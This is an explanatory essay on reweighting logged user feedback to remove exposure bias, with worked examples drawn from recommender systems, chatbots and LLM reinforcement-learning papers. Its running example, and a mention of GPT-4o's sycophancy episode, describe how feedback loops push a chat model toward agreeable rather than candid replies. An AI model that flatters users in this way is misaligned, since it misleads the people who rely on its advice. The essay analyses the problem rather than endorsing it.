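Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested reweighting on film ratings for which they knew every true value. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings scarce, as in real data. One set of predictions had five stars for some one-star films, and another had five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. Reweighting the revealed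 ratings recovered both true values.

Developers can also use reweighting to estimate how a successor would perform before any user tries it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) weights each reaction by the new model's probability of giving the reply divided by the old model's. Suppose the successor would be candid half the time. Each approval of an agreeable reply then counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each approval of a candid one as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted total is 650 out of 1,000, so the successor's estimated approval rate is 65%, compared with the predecessor's 61%.

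The same weights also work in training. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes dividing the model's error on each example by that example's propensity, so that rare examples have more influence. If the advice model's successor imitated approved replies with these weights, 46% of its replies would be agreeable (600 out of every 1,300). Without the weights, it took 15 generations to reach that share.

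However, further rounds of weighted imitation would leave the share at 46%, because each round corrects for the previous model's leaning and trains the new model to give the two replies in proportion to their approval rates. To get a model that is nearly always candid, the developer would have to train it to prefer whichever reply has the higher approval rate.

### What the correction assumes

Reweighting requires the developer to know the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues contrast systems that choose what people see, such as those that place advertisements, with streaming services where people pick their own films. The first kind can record the propensities, but researchers have to estimate them for the second. A chatbot belongs to the first kind because it calculates a probability for every word it writes.

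Filtering the log changes the correct divisor. Suppose a developer randomly discards half of the agreeable replies to make the data more varied. Only 270 approvals remain, and dividing them by 0.9 would wrongly give an approval rate of 30%. The correct divisor is 0.45, the probability that a reply was agreeable and was kept.

The log must also have full support, which means that the predecessor had some chance of giving every reply the successor might give. The advice model never asks people what they are hoping for. Suppose a successor would ask 20% of the time and split the rest equally between agreeable and candid replies. The agreeable and candid replies would contribute 52 percentage points of approval, and the questions could contribute anywhere from 0 to 20. The successor's overall approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 72%, and a larger log from the same predecessor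 wouldn't narrow the range.

Finally, the correction requires that no hidden factor affect both which reply a user gets and how the user reacts. Suppose 500 easy-going users approve of 80% of replies, whether candid or not, and 500 critical users approve of 40%. The model is candid with half of the easy-going users but a tenth of the critical ones.

| | Easy-going users | Critical users | All users |
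|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals of candid replies | 200 of 250 | 20 of 50 | 220 of 300 (73%) |
| Approvals of agreeable replies | 200 of 250 | 180 of 450 | 380 of 700 (54%) |

Candid replies seem much more popular, although neither group prefers them. Dividing by the overall propensities, 0.3 and 0.7, gives the same wrong answer, but dividing by each group's own propensities gives 60% for both kinds of reply.

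The developer can make this correction only if the log includes whatever the model used to tell the groups apart, such as its memories of earlier conversations. This assumption is easier to defend for chatbots than for many recommender systems if the log records the model's complete input, because the rest of the model's choice is random.

Reweighting for exposure does not correct for differences in who leaves a rating. Suppose users approve of 70% of candid replies and 60% of agreeable ones. If 5% of users who dislike a candid reply rate it, but only 1% of users do so in all other cases, then only about 32% of the ratings for candid replies would be positive, compared with 60% for agreeable ones. Correcting this requires an estimate of how likely each kind of user is to leave a rating, which is harder to obtain than the model's own probabilities of giving each reply.

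### How rare replies make estimates unreliable

An unbiased estimate can still be far off by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that error. With 900 agreeable replies and 100 candid ones, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the agreeable approval rate and 4.6 points for the candid one. Agreeable replies would appear more popular in about one in 50 such logs. That risk grows quickly as candid replies become rarer.

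| Share of candid replies | Number in 1,000 conversations | Weight on each | Standard error | Conversations needed for a standard error of 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 4.6 points | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 6.5 points | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 14.5 points | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 200 | 20.5 points | 20,000 |

If only 1% of replies are candid, about one log in four gives the wrong ranking of the two kinds of reply. The problem is much worse for a chatbot's full replies, because any particular long text has a tiny probability.

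One way to describe the loss is the effective sample size, which Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, report alongside their estimates. It is usually calculated as

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The 1,000 conversations are worth about 360 equally weighted ones for the successor that is candid half the time, but only about 123 for one that is candid 90% of the time. The more a successor differs from its predecessor, the less a developer can learn about it from the predecessor's log.

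### Reducing the random error

The standard errors above are for the share of approvals among replies of each kind. The basic propensity formula is less precise because it doesn't adjust for how many candid replies the model happened to give. Suppose the model happens to give 110 candid replies instead of 100, and users approve of 77. Dividing 77 by 0.1 and then by 1,000 gives an approval rate of 77%, although users approved of only 70% of the candid replies. Such fluctuations raise the standard error for candid replies from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points.

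Self-normalisation removes this source of error by dividing by the total of the weights instead of the number of conversations:

self-normalised estimate = sum of (approval / propensity) / sum of (1 / propensity)

With 110 candid replies, the estimate is 770/1,100, or 70%. In general, the estimate is slightly biased but more stable. In the film-rating test, Schnabel and colleagues found the bias negligible. Self-normalisation reduced the random variation in their estimates of prediction error, in one case from 0.031 to 0.012, but did not help with estimates of ranking quality.

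Clipping caps the weights so that a few rare replies can't dominate the result, but it can introduce a much larger bias. If the developer caps the weights at 5, the basic formula's standard error for candid replies halves to 4.0 points, but the estimate falls from 70% to 35%, which makes candid replies seem far less popular than agreeable ones. Self-normalising would correct the estimate in this simple example, where all candid replies have the same weight, but not in every log where the weights vary. A tight cap preserves some of the predecessor's influence because it reduces the weight of the replies that the predecessor seldom gave. Raja and Vats instead penalise extreme weights during training, which also trades some correction for stability.

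Another approach, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, uses a reward model instead of weights. With enough data, a model such as Meta's predictor of Love reactions need not score a kind of reply higher just because it is common in the log. But a model trained on the log is fitted mostly to what the predecessor usually said, so it may be inaccurate for the replies a successor would give.

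Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts with the reward model's prediction and uses the logged reactions to correct it:

estimate = average of [predicted approval + weight × (actual approval − predicted approval)]

When estimating approval of candid replies, the correction applies only to conversations where the model gave one, and each conversation's correction has a weight of 1/propensity. Suppose the reward model predicts 65% approval for candid replies, but the true figure is 70%. Users approve of 70 of the 100 candid replies instead of the predicted 65. Each of the five extra approvals has a weight of 10, so together they add 50/1,000, or five percentage points, and bring the estimate to 70%.

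| Predicted approval of candid replies | Assumed propensity | Reweighting alone | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (wrong) | 0.1 (right) | 70% | 70% |
| 70% (right) | 0.2 (wrong) | 35% | 70% |
| 65% (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 35% | 67.5% |

The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. It also varies less than the basic formula's estimate, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. In this example, the standard error falls from 8.1 points back to 4.6. However, developers need both a good reward model and a record of propensities, and Dudík and colleagues point out that in practice neither is usually perfect. If the predecessor never gave a certain kind of reply, there are no reactions to correct the prediction, and the estimate is only as good as the reward model's prediction.

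### When people choose between several options

Recommender systems usually show several items at once, so whether someone picks an item depends on what appears beside it. The same is true when a chatbot displays two replies and asks which is better. Choice models deal with this by using the whole set of options. The most common one, the multinomial logit, gives each option a score *V* and predicts

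P(choosing A) = e^(V_A) / sum of e^V over all the options shown

With two options, this is the reward-model formula for comparing replies. A reply with a score of 2 would win 88% of the time against one with a score of 0, but only 27% of the time against one with a score of 3. Its win count is therefore misleading unless you know which replies it competed against.

In *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024) measured both effects with real people. Each participant made 40 choices from sets of four educational courses. The researchers showed five of the courses 3.2 times as often as others. Conventional recommender models then ranked these courses up to 17 places too high out of 50. Showing courses beside unpopular rather than popular alternatives shifted their rank by 8 to 10 places.

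Choice models removed almost all of the bias from over-exposure, but only those that accounted for the full set of options also removed almost all of the bias from competition. Most methods for correcting exposure bias did little about competition, because they correct only for how often an item appears. The size of these effects depends on the study's design, so it doesn't show how large the bias is on a commercial platform.

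Choice models remove one assumption but must make another, about how people choose. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) compares two models, the multinomial logit and the exponomial, that both predict 88.1% of people will pick a strong option over a weak one. When a third option is added and takes 24.5% of the choices, the multinomial logit reduces both original shares in proportion, leaving the weak option with 9.0%. The exponomial leaves it with only 5.3%.

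In simulations where people behaved more like the second model, the multinomial logit misplaced items by an average of 6.4 ranks, depending on what they competed against. The exponomial reduced the average error to 2.0 ranks, and a method that learned the pattern of choice from the data reduced it to 1.6. The simulations included up to 500 choices per person, far more than most real users would provide.

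### What happens over many rounds of recommendation

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, influenced by their own preferences and by the item's position in a recommended list. The researchers trained some recommenders once and retrained others after every round.

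The researchers measured how similar two users' histories were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that either had picked. If two people each chose ten items and had four in common, their similarity would be 4/16, or 25%. They compared this with the similarity that would result from a perfect recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

When the model was trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. When it was retrained repeatedly, their behaviour kept growing more similar without making them any better off. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally became more like their nearest neighbours. Nobody's tastes changed, so exposure alone can make people look alike in a log. In a preliminary test, reweighting made users' behaviour less similar and increased their benefit from the recommendations.

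However, some of this similarity may not come from feedback. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) compared recommenders trained on reactions to their own suggestions with others trained on reactions to random items. In a simulation based on that of Chaney and colleagues, the recommenders trained on random items gave more similar recommendations. In another, built from real film ratings, feedback increased similarity. Even with unbiased data, a recommender may treat people as too much alike because of the way it summarises their tastes. Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with a perfect one, so their measure could also include this effect.

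Krauth and colleagues also developed a correction for repeated retraining. It weights each rating by how likely the recommender was to suggest that item, given its predictions at the time. Many recommenders never suggest the same item to someone twice, which violates the full-support assumption in later rounds. For items that are no longer available, the method uses ratings from earlier rounds when they were.

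In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, about 9%. The best earlier method reached 1.896. Filling the gaps works only if people would react to an item the same way in every round, so it does not account for user shift. In other tests, a model trained on randomly chosen items usually made more accurate predictions than the corrected one.

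### Checking against random exposure

Real data from randomly chosen items are rare because companies don't like to show people things they probably won't want. Yahoo collected such data by displaying random news articles on its front page and recording the clicks. *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) used these data to recreate the log that a particular recommender would have produced. The researchers kept only the random displays in which the recommender would have chosen the same article, then trained and tested new models on that log.

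The table shows results for two ranking methods, BPR and WARP. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the articles people clicked appear near the top of a model's list.

| What chose the articles in the log | Score of new BPR model | Score of new WARP model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.222 | 0.240 |
| Overall popularity | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| An earlier BPR model | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| An earlier WARP model | 0.804 | 0.802 |

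WARP did better on random data and BPR did better on logs from the recommenders, but the differences are well within the margins of error, so they are weak evidence that a log favours some models over others. The jump in scores from about 0.2 to more than 0.8 is much clearer. A recommender that keeps showing a few articles produces a log in which clicks are easy to predict, so a developer who tests a successor on that log could greatly overestimate how well it captures readers' preferences.

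Jadidinejad and colleagues then let the earlier recommenders explore by choosing articles at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. This spread the displays over more articles. The new models' scores on the WARP log fell from about 0.80 to 0.58, closer to the results on random data, but their scores on the BPR log fell only to about 0.80. Chatbots already choose their words at random in a similar way, so their logs contain some exploration, but very few examples of replies they almost never give.

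### Propensities that change over time

A platform's probability of showing something can change from week to week because of new releases, promotions and fashions. Using a single average propensity then causes the same error as in the example of easy-going and critical users, but between periods instead of groups. If a chatbot was more candid in a month when users happened to be more generous, candour would seem more popular than it was. Dividing by the propensity at the time of each conversation corrects this error. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, would have to record which version wrote each reply.

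Many recommender logs record clicks but not what the system displayed, so a missing click may mean that someone disliked an item or never saw it. In *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) use such logs to estimate propensities that change over time. They assume that when someone clicked an item, the platform was probably also showing similar items and popular ones, and that it would have shown the clicked item slightly earlier or later too. They train a model on these assumed displays to estimate each item's propensity at each time. The method gives less weight to an interaction that follows a long gap in a person's history, and sets a minimum propensity to prevent extreme weights.

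Huang and colleagues tested the method on logs of films, music and books. They measured how often the next item a person chose was among a recommender's top ten suggestions. Adding their method raised this rate by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the recommender and the dataset. It also beat an earlier propensity-based method by 2 to 7 points. But the test data came from ordinary logs with the same exposure bias as the training data, so some of the gain could come from predicting what the platform would show next. Measuring how much would require a test with items shown at random.

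## How well do these corrections work for language models?

A chatbot's developer can compute the exact propensity of each logged reply, but only by recreating everything that affected the reply: the predecessor's model version, the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), any stored information about the user that the chatbot used, and the sampling settings.

Leaving one of these out can cause large errors. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly a chatbot favours likely words. If a model has learned probabilities of 90% and 10% for two openings, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%. A developer who still used 10% for the rarer opening would give it about an eighth of the weight it should have. System prompts also change. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's during the sycophancy episode, so the same model had different propensities before and after the change. The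 software that runs the model can also matter, since *VESPO* (2026) lists a different inference engine as a source of mismatch. The safest course is to store the probabilities as the model writes.

### Why the weights fail on long replies

The weight on a logged reply is the successor's probability of writing it divided by the predecessor's. Models write one token at a time, so this weight is a product:

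weight of reply = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and each *r* is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for one token, given everything before it.

Small differences between the models compound over a long reply. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models' probabilities for a typical token differ by about 10%. Over 500 tokens, the variances add up to 500 × 0.1², or 5. If the logarithm of a reply's weight follows a bell curve, the effective sample size is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the number of logged replies. The 1% of replies with the largest weights would carry nearly half of the total weight.

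| Length of reply | Effective share of the log | Replies needed to match 1,000 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 61% | 1,650 |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 2,720 |
| 200 tokens | 14% | 7,390 |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 148,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | 22 million |

Most research on this problem concerns models only a few training updates apart, and even then the weights often fail. The average log-ratio per token is −0.005 in the example, but *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run in which it reached −0.15 by the eleventh step. By then, even weights on single tokens had an effective sample size below half the actual sample size. The paper also cites an experiment in which weights on whole replies collapsed between models two to twelve steps apart. A company's successive releases usually differ much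 more than that, so exact reweighting of long replies is unlikely to work between them.

Developers can avoid much of the random error by calculating weights for kinds of reply instead of exact texts. To estimate how often the predecessor would have been candid about someone's essay, a developer could have it write 100 replies to the same request and count the candid ones. The weights would then be as moderate as in the advice case. But this method treats all candid replies as interchangeable. If the successor's candour is gentler than the predecessor's, users' reactions to the old replies will be a poor guide to how they would react to the new ones.

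### Weights with less random error and more bias

Reinforcement learning often reuses replies from a slightly older version of the model, so researchers have devised several importance weights that fluctuate less. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) compares them.

Suppose a reply's first token decides whether it is agreeable or candid. The predecessor starts candidly 10% of the time and the successor 50% of the time, but the two models are otherwise identical. For a candid reply of 500 tokens, the ratio is 5 for the first token and 1 for each of the other 499.

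| Type of weight | On the first token | On each later token | Biased? | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for that token only | 5 | 1 | Yes | Low |
| Product of ratios up to that token | 5 | 5 | No | Grows along the reply |
| Product over the whole reply | 5 | 5 | No | Highest |
| Geometric mean over the whole reply | 1.003 | 1.003 | Yes | Low |

PPO and GRPO, two widely used training methods, weight each token by its own ratio. This corrects the choice of opening but not what follows. The successor would learn how to continue its replies from nine agreeable examples for every candid one, although half of its own replies would be candid. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out more generally that the text before each token still comes from the old model. The possible error grows with how much the two models differ over the whole reply, so the paper's method accepts or rejects entire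 replies.

A method called GSPO uses the geometric mean, which for a 500-token reply is the 500th root of the product of the tokens' probability ratios. A reply that should count five times as much then counts only 0.3% more. This keeps training stable but does almost nothing to undo the predecessor's leaning.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to multiply only the ratios up to the current token. Later ratios average 1 over the replies the predecessor might have written, so leaving them out reduces random error without adding bias. The benefit is greatest for early tokens, because they have the most later ratios to leave out.

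Clipping adds a bias that depends on a token's position. With the standard deviation of 0.1 used earlier, about 5% of first-token weights fall outside the range 0.82 to 1.22. By the hundredth token, about 86% of the cumulative weights fall outside it, so a fixed limit would remove most of the correction. Zhang and colleagues widen the limit in proportion to the square root of the token's position. Their method had the best average results on competition mathematics for both model sizes they tested.

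Developers can also temper the weights, for example by raising them all to a power below 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) tempers them to meet a target effective sample size. In the 500-token example, a power of 0.37 would raise the effective sample from 0.7% of the log to half of it, but a reply that should count five times as much would count only 1.8 times as much.

Good results on mathematics are weak evidence that these corrections work for inherited influence. A correct answer is correct regardless of which model produced the logged data, but user feedback also depends on who the users are and what they are used to.

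### Reweighting the reward model's training data

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies weights to the reward model instead. As reinforcement learning changes the chat model, its replies become less like those the reward model learned from. Collecting more comparisons of the old replies may not correct the resulting errors, because a reward model that can't represent people's preferences perfectly will fit them best on the kinds of reply that are common in its training data.

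The researchers therefore pause training from time to time and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with new weights. For a comparison between replies A and B, the weight is

(new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

Comparisons that the current model would likely produce count for more, and nobody has to label anything new. Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they also made the latest version of the chat model the new reference model for the usual penalty on moving too far.

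The table gives the share of replies that a judge preferred to a reference reply. "Summaries" are summaries of Reddit posts.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

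The weights probably account for only a small part of these gains. To limit random error, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a comparison a million times less likely under the new model counted only about 1.4% less. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training scored 59.6%. Changing the reference model while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without reweighting. The other four points could partly be chance, since results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between runs.

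The experiment also avoided many of the difficulties of deployment data. No real users took part, and the chat replies had at most 106 tokens. Another reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, did both instead, the score still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

A reward model can also be updated without weights. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on old replies and keeps adapting it to the current model's replies. In its experiments, this sped up learning and improved results on a separate test.

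### Replies that the predecessor never gave

Ackermann and colleagues note that language models have full support in theory, because they give every possible text some probability. In practice, some sampling settings exclude unlikely words, and many replies are too rare to appear in the log. Suppose that, on average, the predecessor asks people what they are hoping for in one conversation out of a million. A log of a million conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such reply. If it contains only one, a single person's reaction would determine the estimate for the whole category.

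*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the basic propensity formula leaves out exactly the reward the successor would have earned from the missing replies. Clipping can't correct this error.

Because the formula counts missing replies as zero, the direction of the error depends on how the developer scores reactions. If approval scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a successor that always asks questions gets 0, the worst possible result. If a complaint scores −1 and anything else scores 0, the same successor also gets 0, but here that is the best possible result. The developer would reject the new behaviour under the first system and adopt it under the second, without any evidence about it.

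Sachdeva and colleagues studied three remedies. The first forbids the successor from giving any reply that the predecessor could not have given. This makes the estimates reliable, but it imposes the predecessor's limits on its successors. After several generations, the system would have to check every earlier model before replying. The second remedy limits how often the successor may give replies that the predecessor could not have given. It worked particularly well in their experiments, but it still keeps the successor close to its predecessor. The third uses a reward model to guess how users would react to those replies, which allows new behaviour but makes the results depend on the guesses.

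Research on machine translation gives some reason for optimism. Commercial translation systems usually gave only their most probable translation, so their logs contained no random variation. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) trained a system on such a log, using simulated feedback based on human translations. The best method improved German-to-English translations of TED talks by 2.02 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. A log with random variation gave almost the same gain, 2.09 points. A system tuned directly on the human translations gained 2.82 points.

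The study suggests that variety in the sentences made up for the lack of random choice. The same word appears in many sentences and gets different translations, so the log still contains evidence about which translations work. The study's best method also used a reward model to estimate the quality of translations the system had not chosen.

Chatbots might benefit in the same way. A predecessor that always flatters people about their personal essays but criticises their code would leave some evidence about how users react to criticism. However, people may want blunt criticism of their code but not of their essays, so this evidence could mislead a developer about how users would react to criticism of their essays.

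### Users who don't react

Users choose whether to react to a reply, and knowing every reply's propensity doesn't correct for that choice. Reaction rates also vary widely between products. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant at Google. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot whose users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of replies and a thumbs-down to 2.2%.

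These reactions don't come from a random sample of conversations. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Hearts also record only praise, whereas other feedback can be more negative than positive. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of programmers' follow-up messages, and it classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

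Suppose users like 60% of agreeable replies and 70% of candid ones. If they leave a heart on 1% of the agreeable replies they like but only 0.5% of the candid ones they like, hearts will appear on 0.6% of all agreeable replies and 0.35% of all candid ones. A reward model trained to predict hearts would favour agreeable replies. The developer couldn't work out what users liked from the hearts alone, since the 0.35% could also come from users liking 35% of candid replies and leaving a heart on 1% of those.

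In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate whether a user likes a reply from whether the user is inclined to act on it. They assume that a visible reaction, such as copying the reply, occurs only if both are true. If there is no reaction, the user may have liked the reply without acting, or may have disliked it. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely each explanation is and uses these probabilities to train the reward model. They prove that the method is unbiased if the probabilities are correct. But a log of reactions shows only how often liking and the inclination to act occur together, so estimating each one separately requires further assumptions or outside information.

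The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three sets of rated replies, after hiding some of the ratings to imitate users who don't react. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Ordinary reweighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

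Ordinary reweighting, which still treated every missing reaction as dislike, helped little and made the predictions worse on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM did much better, but the tests used an artificial rule to decide which ratings to hide, and real users may be harder to model. Every method did worse as the share of satisfied users who reacted fell from 90% to 10%, and even 10% is far above the rate of hearts on Meta AI.

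*CleanRM* (2026) uses outside information instead. It treats clicks and likes as labels that are sometimes wrong and corrects them with a small set of reliable ones. If paid reviewers supplied the reliable labels, the corrected reward model could reflect their tastes instead of users'.

### Why live training stays close to on-policy

A developer can avoid most of the problems with weights by training only on recent replies from the current model. Every weight is then 1, and *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that the effective sample size equals the full sample size. The paper describes a training system that keeps its data close to this ideal.

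Cursor does the same with real users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and no suggestion scores 0. Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

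The standard training formula is correct only for suggestions from the model being trained, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions from users, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Cursor's Composer, Jackson and colleagues also say that training on data from earlier versions (off-policy training) would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

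Few companies can update a model this quickly. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, 2017) called live learning unrealistic for commercial translation because it adds delay and companies want to test updates before releasing them. On-policy training can also get stuck the way greedy retraining can. If Cursor's model stops making a certain kind of suggestion, later versions won't learn whether programmers have come to want it.

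On-policy training removes the mismatch between the model that wrote the replies and the model that learns from them, but it leaves earlier models' effects on users in place. If a year of agreeable advice has made users less receptive to candour, training on an on-policy log will still make the model more agreeable. If programmers begin to write code the way Cursor's model predicts, they will accept more of its suggestions, no matter how recent the data is.

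## What can reweighting not remove?

Suppose the invented advice model has been in service for a year, and its users have got used to agreement. They now approve of 75% of agreeable replies, up from 60%, and 50% of candid ones, down from 70%. The model still agrees 90% of the time. A new log of 1,000 requests gives these results:

| Type of reply | Times given | Approvals | Reweighted approvals | Estimated approval rate | Rate among people who never used the model |
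|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 900 | 675 | 750 | 75% | 60% |
| Candid | 100 | 50 | 500 | 50% | 70% |

Both estimates are exactly right for the people in the log. But a successor trained now to give whichever kind of reply has the higher approval rate will be agreeable, while the same method a year earlier would have made it candid. People who never used the predecessor would still prefer candour.

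The log contains 13.5 approved agreeable replies for every approved candid one. That ratio is the product of three numbers:

13.5 = 9 × 0.86 × 1.75

The factor of 9 is exposure bias, because the model gave nine agreeable replies for each candid one. The factor of 0.86 is users' original taste for agreeable replies relative to candid ones (60% divided by 70%), and the factor of 1.75 is the change in that taste. Reweighting removes the 9 and leaves 1.5, the product of the other two. People who had always liked agreeable replies 1.5 times as much as candid ones would have produced the same figure. A larger log or a doubly robust estimate wouldn't help, because both still reflect how current users react.

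### Reactions under a different history

A user's reaction depends on both the reply and the user's history with the model. Reweighting changes how much each kind of reply counts, but every reaction in the log still comes from someone with a history of using the predecessor. To remove user shift, a developer would need to know how the same people would have reacted after a different history.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) analyses a general version of this problem. Suppose a lender predicts each applicant's risk with a fixed formula, prediction = *x*, where *x* measures the applicant's debts, and the outcomes also equal *x*. The debts may cause the defaults while the prediction has no effect, or the prediction may cause all of them because the lender charges risky applicants more.

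| Explanation | Outcome under the old formula | Outcome if a new formula predicts *x*/2 |
|---|---|---|
| outcome = *x* | *x* | *x* |
| outcome = 0.7*x* + 0.3 × prediction | *x* | 0.85*x* |
| outcome = prediction | *x* | 0.5*x* |

All three explanations fit the old data perfectly but imply different outcomes under a new formula. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that data from one deterministic model can't show which explanation is right without further assumptions. The lender can work out the effect of predictions if it records them and they vary at random between similar people. The result then holds for any new model whose predictions the old one also had some chance of making.

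Ignoring the effect adds error that grows with the difference between the two models. In the paper's simplest case, the extra error is the strength of the effect multiplied by the typical gap between their predictions. If each one-point change in the prediction moves the outcome by 0.3 points and the models typically differ by 20 points, the extra error is typically 6 points.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also find ways to estimate a prediction's effect without random variation, for example by comparing people just either side of a cut-off when predictions fall into a few categories. These methods assume that the prediction's effect adds to everything else that affects the outcome. The researchers recommend using such estimates to guide small changes to a model, so the estimates offer little help in comparing two very different predecessors.

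A chatbot chooses its replies partly at random, so researchers can use its log to learn how a single reply affects the user's next reaction, but it is much harder to learn how a year of replies affects people.

### Weighting whole histories

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment lasts for months. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) discusses the HIV drug AZT. Doctors prescribe it based partly on a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and earlier doses affect that count. Researchers who ignore the count may blame the drug for the poor health of the people who received it, but adjusting for the count in the usual way can remove part of the drug's own effect.

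Chatbots create the same difficulty. A user's mood or opinion affects what the model says next, and the model's earlier replies helped form that mood or opinion. Adjusting for how much each user currently likes agreement would hide the change a developer wants to measure.

Robins and colleagues instead weight each patient's entire treatment history:

weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)

Each *p* is the probability of the treatment the patient received at that point, given their earlier treatment and health. A patient with a weight of 4 counts as four people. In the enlarged population, treatment no longer depends on the health measures the researchers recorded, so they can compare different treatment histories fairly.

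In principle, a developer could do the same with replies. Some users get more candid replies than others by chance, and the model's own probabilities supply every *p*. To estimate how people would react after receiving only candid advice, the developer would average over users whose replies all happened to be candid. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* gives the formula for such an average, which includes only people whose history matches the history being studied. But if each reply has a 10% chance of being candid, only one user in ten billion would get ten candid replies in a row.

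A less extreme comparison makes use of more people. Suppose the developer wants to know how users would react after using a model that is candid half the time. Every user's history is now relevant, but the weights vary more with each request:

| Advice requests per user | Users in the log for each effective user | Users needed to match 1,000 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2,800 |
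| 5 | 165 | 165,000 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 27 million |
| 20 | 750 million | 750 billion |

Robins and colleagues warn that the weights often vary enormously when treatment extends over time. They reduce the variation by assuming a simple relationship between dose and outcome, for example that the outcome depends only on the total dose. They can then use stabilised weights, whose numerator is the probability of each treatment given only past treatment. A developer could similarly assume that only the number of candid replies matters, not their order.

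However, users' experiences become more alike as their histories lengthen. After 100 requests, about 97% of users would have received between 4 and 16 candid replies, and hardly anyone would have experienced anything like a model that is candid half the time. The developer would have to extrapolate to 50% candour from users who saw 4% to 16%, and could not confirm from the log that the trend continues that far.

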